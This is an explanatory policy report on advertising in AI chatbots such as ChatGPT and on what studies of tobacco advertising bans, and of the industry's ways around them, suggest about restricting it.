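# What past advertising bans teach about restricting advertising in AI chatbots

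## What does advertising in chatbots look like today?

Conversational advertising appears beside or within a person's exchange with a chatbot. It became a large business in 2026. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to some US users on 9 February 2026, and by late October it was selling them in 89 countries. Microsoft was already selling advertisements in its assistant, Copilot, and Google sells them around the AI-written summaries in its search results.

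Most of this advertising is labelled and kept separate from the chatbot's answer. But an operator could also sell a place inside the answer, so that the chatbot recommends a product because someone paid. In January 2026, before the first ChatGPT advertisement ran, US senator Edward Markey warned OpenAI in a letter that advertising in conversations could deceive users, take advantage of their emotional connection with the chatbot and undermine their privacy.

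### Where an advertisement can sit

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word (or piece of a word). When a person sends a message, the operator's software combines it with the conversation so far, sometimes passages from the web, and the operator's own instructions, called the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. The model generates its answer from this combined text, one piece at a time. Its recommendations therefore depend on its training and on whatever the operator has put into that text, and anyone who controls either one can change them.

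Advertisements can enter a chatbot's response at several points. The simplest kind is the separated advertisement, a labelled box that other software adds below the answer after the model has finished. The model need not receive any of the advertisement's text. A sponsored link appears closer to the answer, among or next to the links that accompany it, and may look much like them apart from its label.

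The third place is the answer itself. A paid mention is a brand, product or claim that appears in the chatbot's own words because someone paid or stands to earn from it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot built for a user study that did this. Its software picked a product from a list and used the product's description and web address to work it into the reply, with a prompt designed to do so subtly and only when the product was relevant. Readers can skip a box or a link and still have the whole answer, but they can't separate out a paid mention as easily, because the chatbot would have given a different answer without it.

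### How ChatGPT advertisements work

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it planned to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told users subscriptions remained its long-term priority and that the $20-a-month Plus and $200-a-month Pro plans would stay free of advertisements. The US test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the Free plan can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

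OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, based on account information or a prediction of the user's age. However, Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May, US advertisers could also reach people who had not logged in. OpenAI has no account information from which to determine a logged-out visitor's age.

The advertisement itself looks ordinary: the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link, all below ChatGPT's response. Choosing it takes more work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other, and uses both to fetch advertisements that might fit. A language model with extra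 training for the job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. Filters remove those that fail on relevance, budget or policy, an auction settles placement and price, and a last check can still suppress an advertisement that is unsuitable or late. A different model writes a neutral introduction for each one. (So some of the text around a ChatGPT advertisement does come from a language model, though not from the one that wrote the answer.)

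The auction is a relevance-weighted second-price auction, a type common in online advertising, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* help page for advertisers. In the usual version, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 per click with a relevance score of 0.9, and a kitchenware shop bids $4 with a score of 0.5. The meal-kit company wins, 2.7 to 2.0, and pays 2.0 / 0.9, or about $2.22 per click. These scores are invented, but the bids are within the $3 to $5 per click that OpenAI suggests as a starting maximum. Because a higher bid can partly make up for lower relevance, the user doesn't necessarily see the most relevant ad.

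Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and can ask the system to aim for purchases. By the end of August, most campaigns used click-based or outcome-based bidding, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore earns more when people act on the ads they see, which gives it a motive to let commercial considerations influence the answers, though it has promised not to.

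### The five principles

That promise is one of five principles that OpenAI set out for its advertising.

- **Mission alignment:** advertising helps pay for free and low-cost access to ChatGPT.
- **Answer independence:** advertisements do not influence answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Every advertisement carries a label and stands visually apart from the answer.
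- **Conversation privacy:** advertisers receive only totals, such as numbers of views and clicks, and no chats, memories or personal details.
- **Choice and control:** users can dismiss an advertisement, find out why they saw it, delete their advertising data and manage personalisation.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI will use performance data and feedback to make advertisements more relevant, while keeping them separate from answers.

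With answer independence, OpenAI promises that ads are labeled and separate from answers, and that money does not influence the answers. Anyone with a free account can check the labels and the separation, but nobody outside the company can check whether money has influenced an answer, because that depends on the model's training and system prompt. The best evidence for OpenAI's claim is EconoTimes's report that the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that generates responses. The advertising side receives information from the conversation, but the ad is not passed back to that system. This is good evidence that the choice of a particular ad does not influence an answer, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI trains the answering model over the years, for which users have only the company's word.

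OpenAI sets its own advertising principles and can revise them. It has already loosened its rules on ad placement. Since April, medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocks ads by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

### How far they reach

After the US test, OpenAI quickly expanded advertising to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and in late August to 31 European countries. On 31 August it reported an annualised advertising revenue run rate of $1 billion, the amount a year at that month's pace would bring in. With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar per user per year.

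On 21 October, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that it sold advertising in 89 countries, had drawn over 100,000 advertisers to date and had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries after the same expansion, but it also gives 63 for September, and adding 26 makes 89, so OpenAI's figure looks right. The number of people who see advertisements must be smaller than 1.2 billion, since that total includes people on ad-free plans, under-18 accounts and users in countries where OpenAI does not yet sell advertising.

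The number of advertisers may matter more for enforcement than the number of countries. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the first brands in the test each had to commit at least $200,000, so there can't have been many. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service tool to US advertisers of all sizes. The Information reported 20,000 advertisers in late August, which would be a fivefold increase in about two months.

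The formats are changing too. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an advertisement chat with a chatbot that the business sponsors. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), reporting for the Korean outlet iNews24, wrote that these conversations are clearly labeled as advertising and run separately from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat. OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adapts an advertisement's wording to the conversation. In October it added a visual advertising format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image.

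Sponsored Agents fit the principles as written, since they are still labeled and kept separate from ChatGPT's answers. But the advertisement is now a conversation, and a person can switch with one click from asking ChatGPT for advice to asking a seller's chatbot.

### Other companies

Google places advertisements closer to the answer than OpenAI does. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that advertisements can appear above, below and, in eligible markets, within AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results. Google draws these advertisements from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns and ranks them with its existing auction. Its chatbot, Gemini, carried no sponsored buttons in late March 2026, though Google was not ruling them out, according to Search Engine Land (2026). Microsoft, like OpenAI,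 keeps Copilot's advertisements separate from the response.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and advertisements it shows them on its other services. A rule that covered only what appears in the chat would not apply to this practice.

Anthropic markets its chatbot, Claude, as ad-free. Early in 2026 it ran a campaign around the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

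### What an outside audit found

Most of what the public knows about ChatGPT's advertisements comes from OpenAI. The main independent evidence is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a study by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, published on 5 August 2026 and summarised in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They ran a sock puppet audit, in which researchers operate invented accounts and record what a service shows to each. Their 91 accounts represented people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, modelled on neighbourhood characteristics. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers.

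That is about one advertisement for every 35 conversations. By contrast, Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports advertisements in 72% of responses to shopper-like prompts, such as those asking where to buy something or naming a price limit. Evertune is a vendor with an interest in the channel, but the two results are compatible because it used the prompts most likely to attract advertisers and ran them later, about four months after the self-service tool opened.

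Accounts standing for lower-income people were more likely to receive advertisements, whatever their race. The odds ratio was 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, which sounds like nothing until it compounds. If the relation holds evenly across the range, an account modelled on a neighbourhood $50,000 richer has 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, of the poorer account's odds. (Because 0.98 is a rounded figure, the true share could lie anywhere from about 28% to 47%.)

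The researchers could not explain the income gap. It might come from advertisers' targeting, the value the system puts on different audiences, or differences between the accounts' conversations, so the result does not establish that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. They found no significant relation between race and advertising, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle that question. The income gap could well be wider among real users, since anyone who pays $20 a month sees no advertisements.

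The audit also found that the advertisements were clearly separated from the text of the answers, which supports the part of answer independence that outsiders can check. Collecting visible advertisements can't show whether the answers themselves contain unlabelled paid mentions, because these would look like any other sentence.

### Why compare older bans

Lawmakers have restricted advertising by product, audience, and technique, and all three kinds of restriction are relevant to chatbots. Tobacco bans restrict what can be advertised. The Canadian province of Quebec has restricted advertising aimed at children under thirteen since 1980. Rules against subliminal advertising restrict the use of messages too brief or too faint for people to perceive consciously.

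OpenAI's private rules already restrict which products can be advertised, how advertisements are presented and who sees them. Its *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, bar advertisers from promoting tobacco, alcohol or gambling, and from imitating ChatGPT's appearance or voice in a way that makes an advertisement look like part of the product. OpenAI also excludes under-18s from its advertising audience. A legislature could write any of these restrictions into law, or go further and ban paid mentions outright.

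The parallels aren't exact. Tobacco bans exist because smoking kills people, and an advertisement for a meal kit does no comparable harm. The main worry with chatbots is that people will mistake paid advice for impartial advice. That is closer to the worry about subliminal messages, and closer still to the worry about product placement, the paid inclusion of a product or brand in editorial or entertainment content. Tobacco is still a useful comparison because companies have looked for ways around its bans for decades.

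Some terms from the history of advertising bans also apply to chatbots. A partial ban covers some media or forms of promotion, while a comprehensive ban covers all direct and indirect advertising, promotion and sponsorship of a product. Substitution is the movement of promotional spending from banned channels to permitted ones. Brand stretching is the use of a restricted product's brand on other goods or events to keep it visible. OpenAI's rules leave some room for brand stretching. A casino cannot advertise gambling in ChatGPT, but it may be able to advertise its hotel rooms if gambling is not the focus.

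A law that prohibited only paid mentions would be a partial ban. Advertisers could move the money they spend on them to labelled boxes and sponsored agents, which might be what the legislature wanted, or to a format the law's drafters had not thought of.

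## Did tobacco advertising bans reduce smoking?

Tobacco advertising bans probably reduced smoking, though by less than campaigners often claim. In rich countries, banning nearly all tobacco promotion seems to have cut consumption by about 5 to 7%. Bans on only one or two media had effects too small for economists to distinguish from zero. The estimates for poorer countries are larger but less reliable.

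Tobacco companies have long argued that advertising only moves smokers from one brand to another. If so, a ban would save the industry money without reducing smoking. Health groups reply that advertising also attracts new smokers and keeps others from quitting. Because both sides accept that advertising affects brand choice, economists have mostly studied how many cigarettes, or how much tobacco, a whole country buys with and without a ban.

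### Why closing one medium does little

The usual explanation is diminishing returns. Saffer's *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (2003) describes an advertising response function, a curve that relates an industry's advertising spending to how much people buy. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, because the hundredth advertisement a person sees has less effect than the first. Tobacco and alcohol companies spend about 6 to 9% of their sales on advertising, compared with roughly 3% for the average American firm, so they are probably near the flat end. That would also explain why studies that correlate national advertising spending with national smoking usually find no effect, since they compare high levels of advertising with slightly higher ones.

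An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can offset much of a partial ban by moving its spending to other media. A cigarette firm spreads 100 units of spending equally over five media, and the response in each medium is the square root of the spending there. Each medium gets 20 units and yields about 4.47, for a total of 22.4. If a government bans advertising in one medium and the firm moves that money to the other four, each gets 25 units and yields 5, for a total of 20. Closing a fifth of the media to advertising therefore reduces the total response by only about 11%.

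| Media still open | Spending in each | Total response | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 22.4 | none |
| 4 | 25 | 20.0 | 11% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 50 | 14.1 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 55% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Closing the first medium reduces the response to the firm's advertising by 2.4 units, and closing the last reduces it by 10. A legislature that closes only four of the five media has done most of the political work but achieves about half the effect of closing all five.

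This result depends on the firm's budget staying at 100. If the firm dropped the 20 units it spent in the closed medium, its response would fall to 17.9, a loss of 20%, so moving the money roughly halves the loss. If it raised its budget to 125, its response would return to 22.4, and the ban would only have made its advertising more expensive. Cigarette companies have a reason to keep spending. Saffer points out that a few large firms dominate the industry and compete more through advertising than through price, and that a firm's market share follows its share of the industry's advertising. A firm that cut back alone would therefore expect to lose market share.

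### Comparing countries

In *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999, published in 2000) tested the prediction with data from 1970 to 1992 on 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For each country and year, they counted how many of seven media were covered by a legal ban on tobacco advertising: television, radio, outdoor advertising, print, cinema, shops and sponsorship. They classed a policy as weak if it covered up to two media, limited if it covered three or four, and comprehensive if it covered five or more.

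They then estimated how consumption differed under the three kinds of policy, controlling for cigarette prices, income, unemployment and the share of filter cigarettes. They also used fixed effects, which remove constant differences between countries and changes that affected every country in a given year. This roughly tests whether smoking fell more in countries that tightened their laws than in countries that didn't.

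The working paper estimated that comprehensive bans cut consumption by 6.3% and that limited bans had little or no effect. The published figures were 5.4% for all tobacco and 7.4% for cigarettes, according to *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007). A country's ban could count as comprehensive with two media still open. If the firm in the example had seven equal media and lost five, the response to its advertising would fall by only 47%. A ban that closed every medium might therefore reduce consumption by more than these estimates suggest.

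The authors also predicted that the ban on outdoor advertising in a legal settlement between US states and the tobacco industry would change little. The US public health agency CDC later summarised Chaloupka's finding that the companies had moved their billboard money into advertising and promotion in shops. Evidence from Massachusetts showed that cigarette advertising in magazines also rose, particularly in those with many young readers.

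A serious weakness of the main result is that it appears only in the years from 1984. Over the whole period from 1970, Saffer and Chaloupka found that comprehensive bans were associated with slightly *higher* consumption in all four of their datasets, though not significantly so. When they dropped the earlier years, comprehensive bans were associated with significantly lower consumption in all four. Their explanation, that too few countries had strong bans before the 1980s to estimate the effect, is plausible. Still, a result that depends on the choice of years deserves less confidence than its significance test implies. An earlier study by Murray Laugesen and Chris Meads, which covered the same number of OECD countries from 1960 to 1986, similarly found that bans reduced smoking only from 1973 on.

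In *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*, Blecher (2008) applied the same coding to 51 countries, 30 of them developing, from 1990 to 2003. Across all 51, comprehensive bans were associated with 6.7% lower consumption per adult, close to the earlier figure, and limited bans had no significant effect. In the developing countries alone, limited bans were associated with 13.6% lower consumption and comprehensive bans with 23.5%. Blecher suggests that poorer smokers respond more strongly in general, including to price, and that people with less schooling may know less about the harm and so be easier for advertisers to persuade.

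The often-cited 23.5% figure is too high even if the study's model is right. The model uses logarithms, and Blecher read its coefficients directly as percentages, which is roughly accurate only when they are small. A coefficient of −0.235 means a fall of 20.9%, and −0.136 means a fall of 12.7%.

The 13.6% estimate for limited bans is even weaker. One of the 30 developing countries had a limited ban in 1990, and none did in 2005. Countries mostly adopt limited bans on their way to comprehensive ones, so the estimate must come from a handful of countries in the middle of a wider campaign against smoking.

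Blecher's second model allows for addiction by including the previous year's smoking as a cause of this year's. In that model, the bans had no significant effect on consumption across 36 countries. In developing countries alone, comprehensive bans had a small effect that was significant only at the 10% level. A small effect in such a model can grow, because each year's fall carries over into the next. If nine tenths of any change carries over, an immediate fall of 1% eventually becomes a fall of 10%. But price and income weren't significant in this model either, and almost everyone agrees that price matters, so the model may just be poor at detecting effects.

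### The US broadcast ban of 1971

The United States banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from 1971. The ban was partial, and economists have studied it more than any other. From 1968 to 1970, a regulation called the Fairness Doctrine had required broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to air anti-smoking messages as well. Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, put the ratio at one message for every four commercials, while Quentin and colleagues put it at one for every five. Once the commercials ended, broadcasters no longer had to air the messages for free, and most of them stopped.

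So viewers lost the advertisements for smoking and the advertisements against it at the same time. Saffer argues that anti-smoking campaigns are small enough for each additional message to have a large effect, and the invented firm illustrates the sizes involved. Suppose broadcasting is one of its five media, with 20 units of commercials. One free anti-smoking message per five commercials makes 4 units of counter-advertising, which reduces the firm's response by 2.0 units if people respond to it by the same square-root rule. The ban lowers the response to the firm's own advertising by 2.4 units but also ends that 2.0-unit reduction, leaving a net loss of 0.4 units, or about 2%. At one free message per four commercials, the net loss is close to zero.

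The real proportions were certainly different, but the studies are about as inconclusive as this sum would lead us to expect. Quentin and colleagues found 15 that used time-series data to compare the years before and after the ban. Five found a significant fall in smoking, seven an insignificant fall and two an insignificant rise. The other found no significant effect and gave no direction. One of the 15 estimated that Americans smoked 3 to 4% less in 1992 than they would have without the ban. In another, Lynne Schneider, Benjamin Klein and Kevin Murphy estimated that consumption rose by 4.9%, which they attributed to the loss of the anti-smoking messages.

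Schneider and her co-authors also noted that cigarette counts can be misleading. The amount of tobacco in each cigarette had been falling since the mid-1950s, and smokers may have compensated by smoking more. People were also switching to cigarettes from other kinds of tobacco. Both trends pushed up the number of cigarettes sold before 1970. When that growth slowed afterwards, researchers who counted cigarettes without accounting for their tobacco content could easily attribute the slowdown to the ban.

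Advertising spending shifted much as the model predicts. According to one of the 15 studies, total spending on cigarette advertising fell at first, while spending on print advertisements rose strongly. According to another, advertising spending grew 200% between 1970 and 1980. American prices roughly doubled over the same decade.

Nearly all of these studies hold price constant, and Tremblay and Tremblay argue that this leaves out part of the ban's effect. In their account, advertising is one of the ways cigarette companies compete, so a ban reduces competition and lets them raise prices. Higher prices then reduce smoking, even if the loss of advertising itself puts no one off. However, the Schneider study considered the opposite possibility, that cigarettes became cheaper after the ban and people smoked more as a result. It's hard to be sure of much about the 1971 ban except that its net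 effect was small.

### The sceptics' case

*Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* (Nelson, 2003) is the most thorough criticism of the cross-country studies. It covers 20 OECD countries from 1970 to 1995. Smoking and the number of media closed to tobacco advertising drift in opposite directions over the decades, so they will correlate even if bans have no effect. Nelson therefore looked at yearly growth rates of cigarette consumption, which don't drift in this way, and found no effect from bans of any severity.

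Nelson also thinks that earlier studies got the causation backwards. As smoking declined, especially among men, smokers lost political influence and legislatures could pass bans with little political risk. To account for this, Nelson used a model to predict how many media each country would ban, then used that number in place of the actual one. The bans still had no significant effect.

This is a strong objection, because fixed effects control for one country always smoking less than another, but not for its smoking already falling faster. In reply, Blecher notes that Nelson reported only some of the models, used data that other researchers can't freely obtain, and left out year effects, which might have absorbed the change of regime that Nelson found around 1985. Growth rates are also poorly suited to detecting a slow effect, since a ban that lowers smoking by half a percent a year would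 be almost invisible in them.

Saffer, however, reports a study with Dhaval Dave that found countries were more likely to ban alcohol advertising when drinking was high. If the same were true of tobacco, the simple comparisons would understate the effect of bans. Nelson's explanation seems more likely for tobacco, given how attitudes to smoking changed, but the direction of the bias isn't obvious in advance.

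*The effect of cigarette advertising bans on consumption* (Capella, Taylor and Webster, 2008) pooled all the published research on these bans and found no significant effect. A later survey of reviews, *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control*, found no clear evidence in any of four reviews that advertising bans reduced smoking.

Much of the research on tobacco advertising bans concerns partial bans. Of the 24 studies that Quentin and colleagues reviewed, 15 covered only the American broadcast ban. Six covered other single countries, and only one of those looked at a complete ban, Finland's from 1977. That ban was associated with 7% lower consumption, but Finland introduced other tobacco rules at about the same time, and the study couldn't separate their effects.

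A finding of "no significant effect" is also weak evidence that a limited ban did nothing. If a comprehensive ban cuts smoking by 7%, then in the square-root example a ban on one medium out of five removes 11% of the response to advertising and should cut smoking by about 0.7%, which is too little for any study of this kind to detect. In Blecher's full sample, the estimate for limited bans is a fall of 2.6%, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 5%. The margin for comprehensive bans runs from a fall of 13% to a rise of under 1%. These ranges overlap so much that the data can't really show that comprehensive bans work better than limited ones. Support for that conclusion depends more on the theory, and on Saffer and Chaloupka's later years, than is usually clear from summaries of the literature.

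In the Quentin review, 18 of the 24 studies found lower consumption under a ban (ten of them significantly), three found higher consumption, and three gave no clear direction. If bans had no effect and the studies were independent, the chance that at least 18 of the 21 studies with a clear direction would find lower consumption would be less than one in a thousand. The studies weren't independent, since most reanalysed the same event in the same country, and journals may prefer studies that find an effect. Even so, the pattern fits a small real effect better than no effect.

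One of the three was Michael Stewart's study of 22 OECD countries, which found consumption 3.8% higher where there was a ban. It grouped all types of ban together, so it provides little evidence about comprehensive ones. Blecher adds that Stewart had worked as a consultant for the European cigarette manufacturers' confederation, though nobody knows whether the confederation paid for this study.

Studies on both sides of the debate code the laws crudely. Laugesen and Meads gave each banned medium one point, so a ban on cinema advertising counted for as much as a ban on television advertising. Saffer and Chaloupka put a country that bans advertising in four media in a different category from one that bans it in five. Blecher got some of the information by surveying prominent people in each country. These schemes also give full weight to laws that nobody enforces. Random mistakes like these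 usually pull an estimate towards zero, so better coding might well show larger effects.

The main studies control for the price of cigarettes, which largely accounts for taxes, since taxes work through price. They mostly don't control for smoke-free laws, limits on sales to minors or public campaigns, and Blecher concedes that governments seldom ban advertising without also doing some of these. Some of the 5 to 7% reduction in smoking attributed to the bans must therefore be due to those other measures.

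### Who starts smoking

Total tobacco consumption is an imprecise measure of how bans affect new smokers. Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence*, reviewed 16 studies of who smokes, who starts and who quits. The studies had about half a million participants in total, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. People under a ban had 20% lower odds of smoking (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.95) and a 37% lower risk of starting (hazard ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.82). They found no association between bans and quitting.

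BMJ Group's announcement reported the first figure as "20% lower prevalence", but it is a 20% reduction in the odds of smoking, which are the number of smokers divided by the number of non-smokers. If 25% of adults smoke, the odds are one to three, and cutting them by 20% brings smoking down to about 21% of adults, a fall of four percentage points, or 16%. In this example, the confidence interval for the new smoking rate runs from 18.5% to 24%.

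Results also varied widely between studies. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between studies that comes from real differences rather than chance, was 98.7% for smoking and 95% for starting to smoke. Bans, populations and methods differed so much that the average predicts little about any one country. Most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group. About four fifths had a moderate risk of bias, and the rest had a high risk.

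Most of these studies looked at partial bans, which according to Saffer and Chaloupka should do almost nothing. Either partial bans do more to keep people from starting to smoke than the consumption data suggest, or the 20% and 37% include a lot of the general decline in smoking. Probably both are true to some extent.

Part of the gap between the two kinds of study arises because most smokers in any year started long ago, so a fall in the number of people who start reduces the total slowly. As another illustration, suppose there are 100 smokers, of whom 4% quit or die each year, while four new people start. If a ban cuts the number who start by 37%, to about 2.5 a year, and changes nothing else, there are 98.5 smokers after one year, 93 after five and 88 after ten. A study that looked for a drop in national cigarette sales in the year of the ban would find a fall of 1.5% at most, and would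 very likely report no significant effect. Saad and colleagues found that the association between bans and smoking was larger in studies that ran for five to ten years than in shorter ones.

Studies of individuals support the idea that advertising recruits new smokers. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an advocacy group, cites a 2011 review of 19 studies that followed more than 29,000 people aged 8 to 18. The review concluded that tobacco advertising and promotion make adolescents more likely to start smoking. In 2012 the US Surgeon General called the relationship between tobacco marketing and young people's smoking causal. Studies like these can overstate the effect because teenagers already drawn to smoking may notice more cigarette advertisements, but following the same people over time removes some of this problem.

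### How large the effect probably is

If a rich country bans tobacco advertising in nearly all channels, a fair guess is that consumption will fall by around 5% within a few years, though neither zero nor 10% would be very surprising. The effect should grow as fewer young people start smoking, but no study has followed complete bans in enough countries to measure by how much. BMJ Group reports that only 17 of the 182 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty ban every form of advertising, promotion and sponsorship that the treaty lists. A ban on a single medium most likely reduces consumption by 1% or less. Estimates for developing countries are probably right that bans reduce smoking, but a true effect half the published size wouldn't be surprising.

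Blecher quotes a consensus that in developed countries a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by about 4%. Saffer and Chaloupka's 6.3% reduction is therefore about what a 16% price rise would achieve, and many governments have imposed rises of that size through tax. The evidence that price rises reduce smoking is also much firmer than the evidence for bans. Akter (2023), in *A systematic review and network meta analysis of population level interventions*, notes that an earlier review found a substantial effect of tobacco prices on smoking and only limited evidence for advertising bans.

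## How did tobacco companies get around the bans?

Tobacco companies got around the bans mostly by moving to kinds of promotion that the laws didn't cover. In the United States, they moved from television to newspapers, magazines and billboards, and later put most of their marketing money into price cuts. Elsewhere, companies have advertised cardamom under the brand name of a restricted chewing product, put designs without brand names on racing cars, and paid people to post on social media. The international tobacco treaty defines advertising broadly enough to cover nearly all of this, but many countries have narrower laws, and even a broad law does little if nobody enforces it.

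### From television to price cuts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has reported on cigarette marketing since 1967 and can compel the big manufacturers to provide their figures. Its *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) therefore gives an unusually long record of what companies did as one advertising channel after another closed to them.

In 1970 tobacco companies spent $217 million on television and radio commercials, about 69% of their advertising budget. The law allowed commercials through 1 January 1971, and the companies still spent $2.2 million on television that year, presumably on that day. In 1971 their spending quadrupled on newspapers, rose fivefold on billboards and posters, and doubled on magazines. These increases totaled $142 million, about two thirds of the drop in broadcast spending.

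Total advertising still fell by 20% that year, and in 1974 it was slightly below its 1970 level even without adjusting for inflation. So the real companies at first moved less of their money than the invented firm in the previous section, which kept its budget constant. Their spending later grew much larger. In a fuller series that also counts promotions such as free samples, it rose from $361 million in 1970 to $15.1 billion in 2003, and most of the growth was in spending other than ordinary advertising.

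| Year | Total, $ million | Television and radio | Newspapers and magazines | Billboards and transit | Discounts, coupons and payments to sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 361 | 61% | 18% | 4% | 9% |
| 1980 | 1,242 | 0 | 46% | 18% | 14% |
| 1998 | 6,733 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 75% |
| 2003 | 15,146 | 0 | 1% | under 1% | 93% |
| 2022 | 8,006 | 0 | about 1% or less | under 1% | 97% |

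The last column is too low for 1970 and 1980 because the FTC didn't collect separate figures on coupons and bonus offers until 1988. Not every shift in the table was a way around a ban. The companies cut newspaper advertising from $358 million in 1981 to $29 million in 1998, though no ban required it.

After the tobacco industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states, companies cut billboard spending from $295 million in 1998 to $9 million in 2000. Their magazine spending rose by a third in 1999, then fell again. But their total spending rose by $1.5 billion in 1999, more than five times the amount they had cut from billboards and transit advertising.

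Nearly all of that increase went into making cigarettes cheaper or paying shops and wholesalers to stock and promote them. The settlement can't be the whole reason, since these categories already made up 68% of spending in 1993. Companies also cut prices to compete with cheaper brands and soften the effect of tax rises. Still, if an advertising ban doesn't restrict discounts, companies can spend the money they save on discounts.

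In 2022 tobacco companies spent $6.9 billion on price discounts, about 79 cents for every pack of 20 sold. Retailers got $5.74 billion of this and wholesalers got $1.14 billion, though one sentence in the FTC report mistakenly gives the wholesalers' figure for retailers. Suppose a pack costs $8 and the whole discount reaches the smoker. Without the discount, the pack would cost about 10% more, and by the estimate in the previous section people would smoke about 4% less. That is most of the reduction in smoking that a comprehensive advertising ban seems to achieve. The CDC says discounts may matter most for people who are sensitive to price, including young people.

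### Shops and packs

Tobacco companies could still advertise in shops long after they were banned from television. American companies spent $12 million on advertising materials in shops in 1970 and $401 million in 1993. By 2022 that had dropped to $37 million, but they also paid retailers $247 million in allowances for things like stocking a brand and placing it well on the shelf. Customers see a wall of cigarette packs behind the till as ordinary stock, though a manufacturer may have paid for the arrangement.

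Companies can also use a pack's colour to convey a message that the law bans in words. From June 2010, a US law barred manufacturers from labelling cigarettes "light", because smokers took the word to mean safer. Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold and kept the gold pack. Smokers who associated gold with "light" could keep buying what they thought was the lighter cigarette.

Some governments responded by taking control of pack design. Under plain packaging, the government sets the pack's colour, typeface and shape and bans logos, leaving the manufacturer only the brand and product name. Australia was the first to require it, in 2012. By 2025, 25 countries had adopted it, according to *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), a release from the World Health Organization's office for the Americas (PAHO). Some governments have also made shops keep cigarettes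 out of sight.

### Cardamom and T-shirts

In 1994, US cigarette companies spent $851 million, 18% of their marketing budget, on brand stretching through goods such as T-shirts, caps and lighters. In the 1998 settlement, they agreed to stop distributing such goods with cigarette branding. They continued to distribute unbranded ones, spending $255 million on them in 2003. A plain cap promotes the brand much less than a Marlboro cap does, so the rule probably removed most of the promotion's value even though much of the spending continued.

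India's cable television rules prohibited advertisements for alcohol and tobacco in 1994. According to Mondaq's *Regulating Surrogate Advertising in India*, manufacturers responded by making limited quantities of legal products under the same brands and advertising those. When a company heavily advertises a product it hardly makes, it is presumably trying to sell something else. Indian lawyers and officials use the term surrogate advertising for promoting a restricted product by advertising a legal one with the same name.

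The Indian government has gone back and forth on surrogate advertising. In February 2009 it amended the cable rules to permit some of it, and in July 2010 a ministry issued a directive that appears to prohibit it again, according to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of tobacco legislation. In 2022 the consumer affairs department prohibited surrogate advertisements for any restricted product, but exempted the mere use of a brand or company name. Goyal concluded in *Of surrogates & brand extensions* that ITC, which makes Wills cigarettes, could still sponsor a Wills World Cup, provided it didn't present the event as an extension of the cigarette brand.

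The latest case is in Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai. In August 2026 its Food and Drug Administration sent notices to three film stars, Shah Rukh Khan, Ajay Devgn and Tiger Shroff, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra FDA Issues Notice To Shah Rukh Khan, Ajay Devgn, Tiger Shroff* (2026). They had appeared in a 2024 advertisement for Vimal Elaichi, a cardamom mouth freshener. Vimal is also a brand of pan masala, a chewing mixture made with areca nut, and the regulator suspects that the advertisement promotes the pan masala, according to CINA Radio's *Vimal Elaichi ad row explained* (2026).

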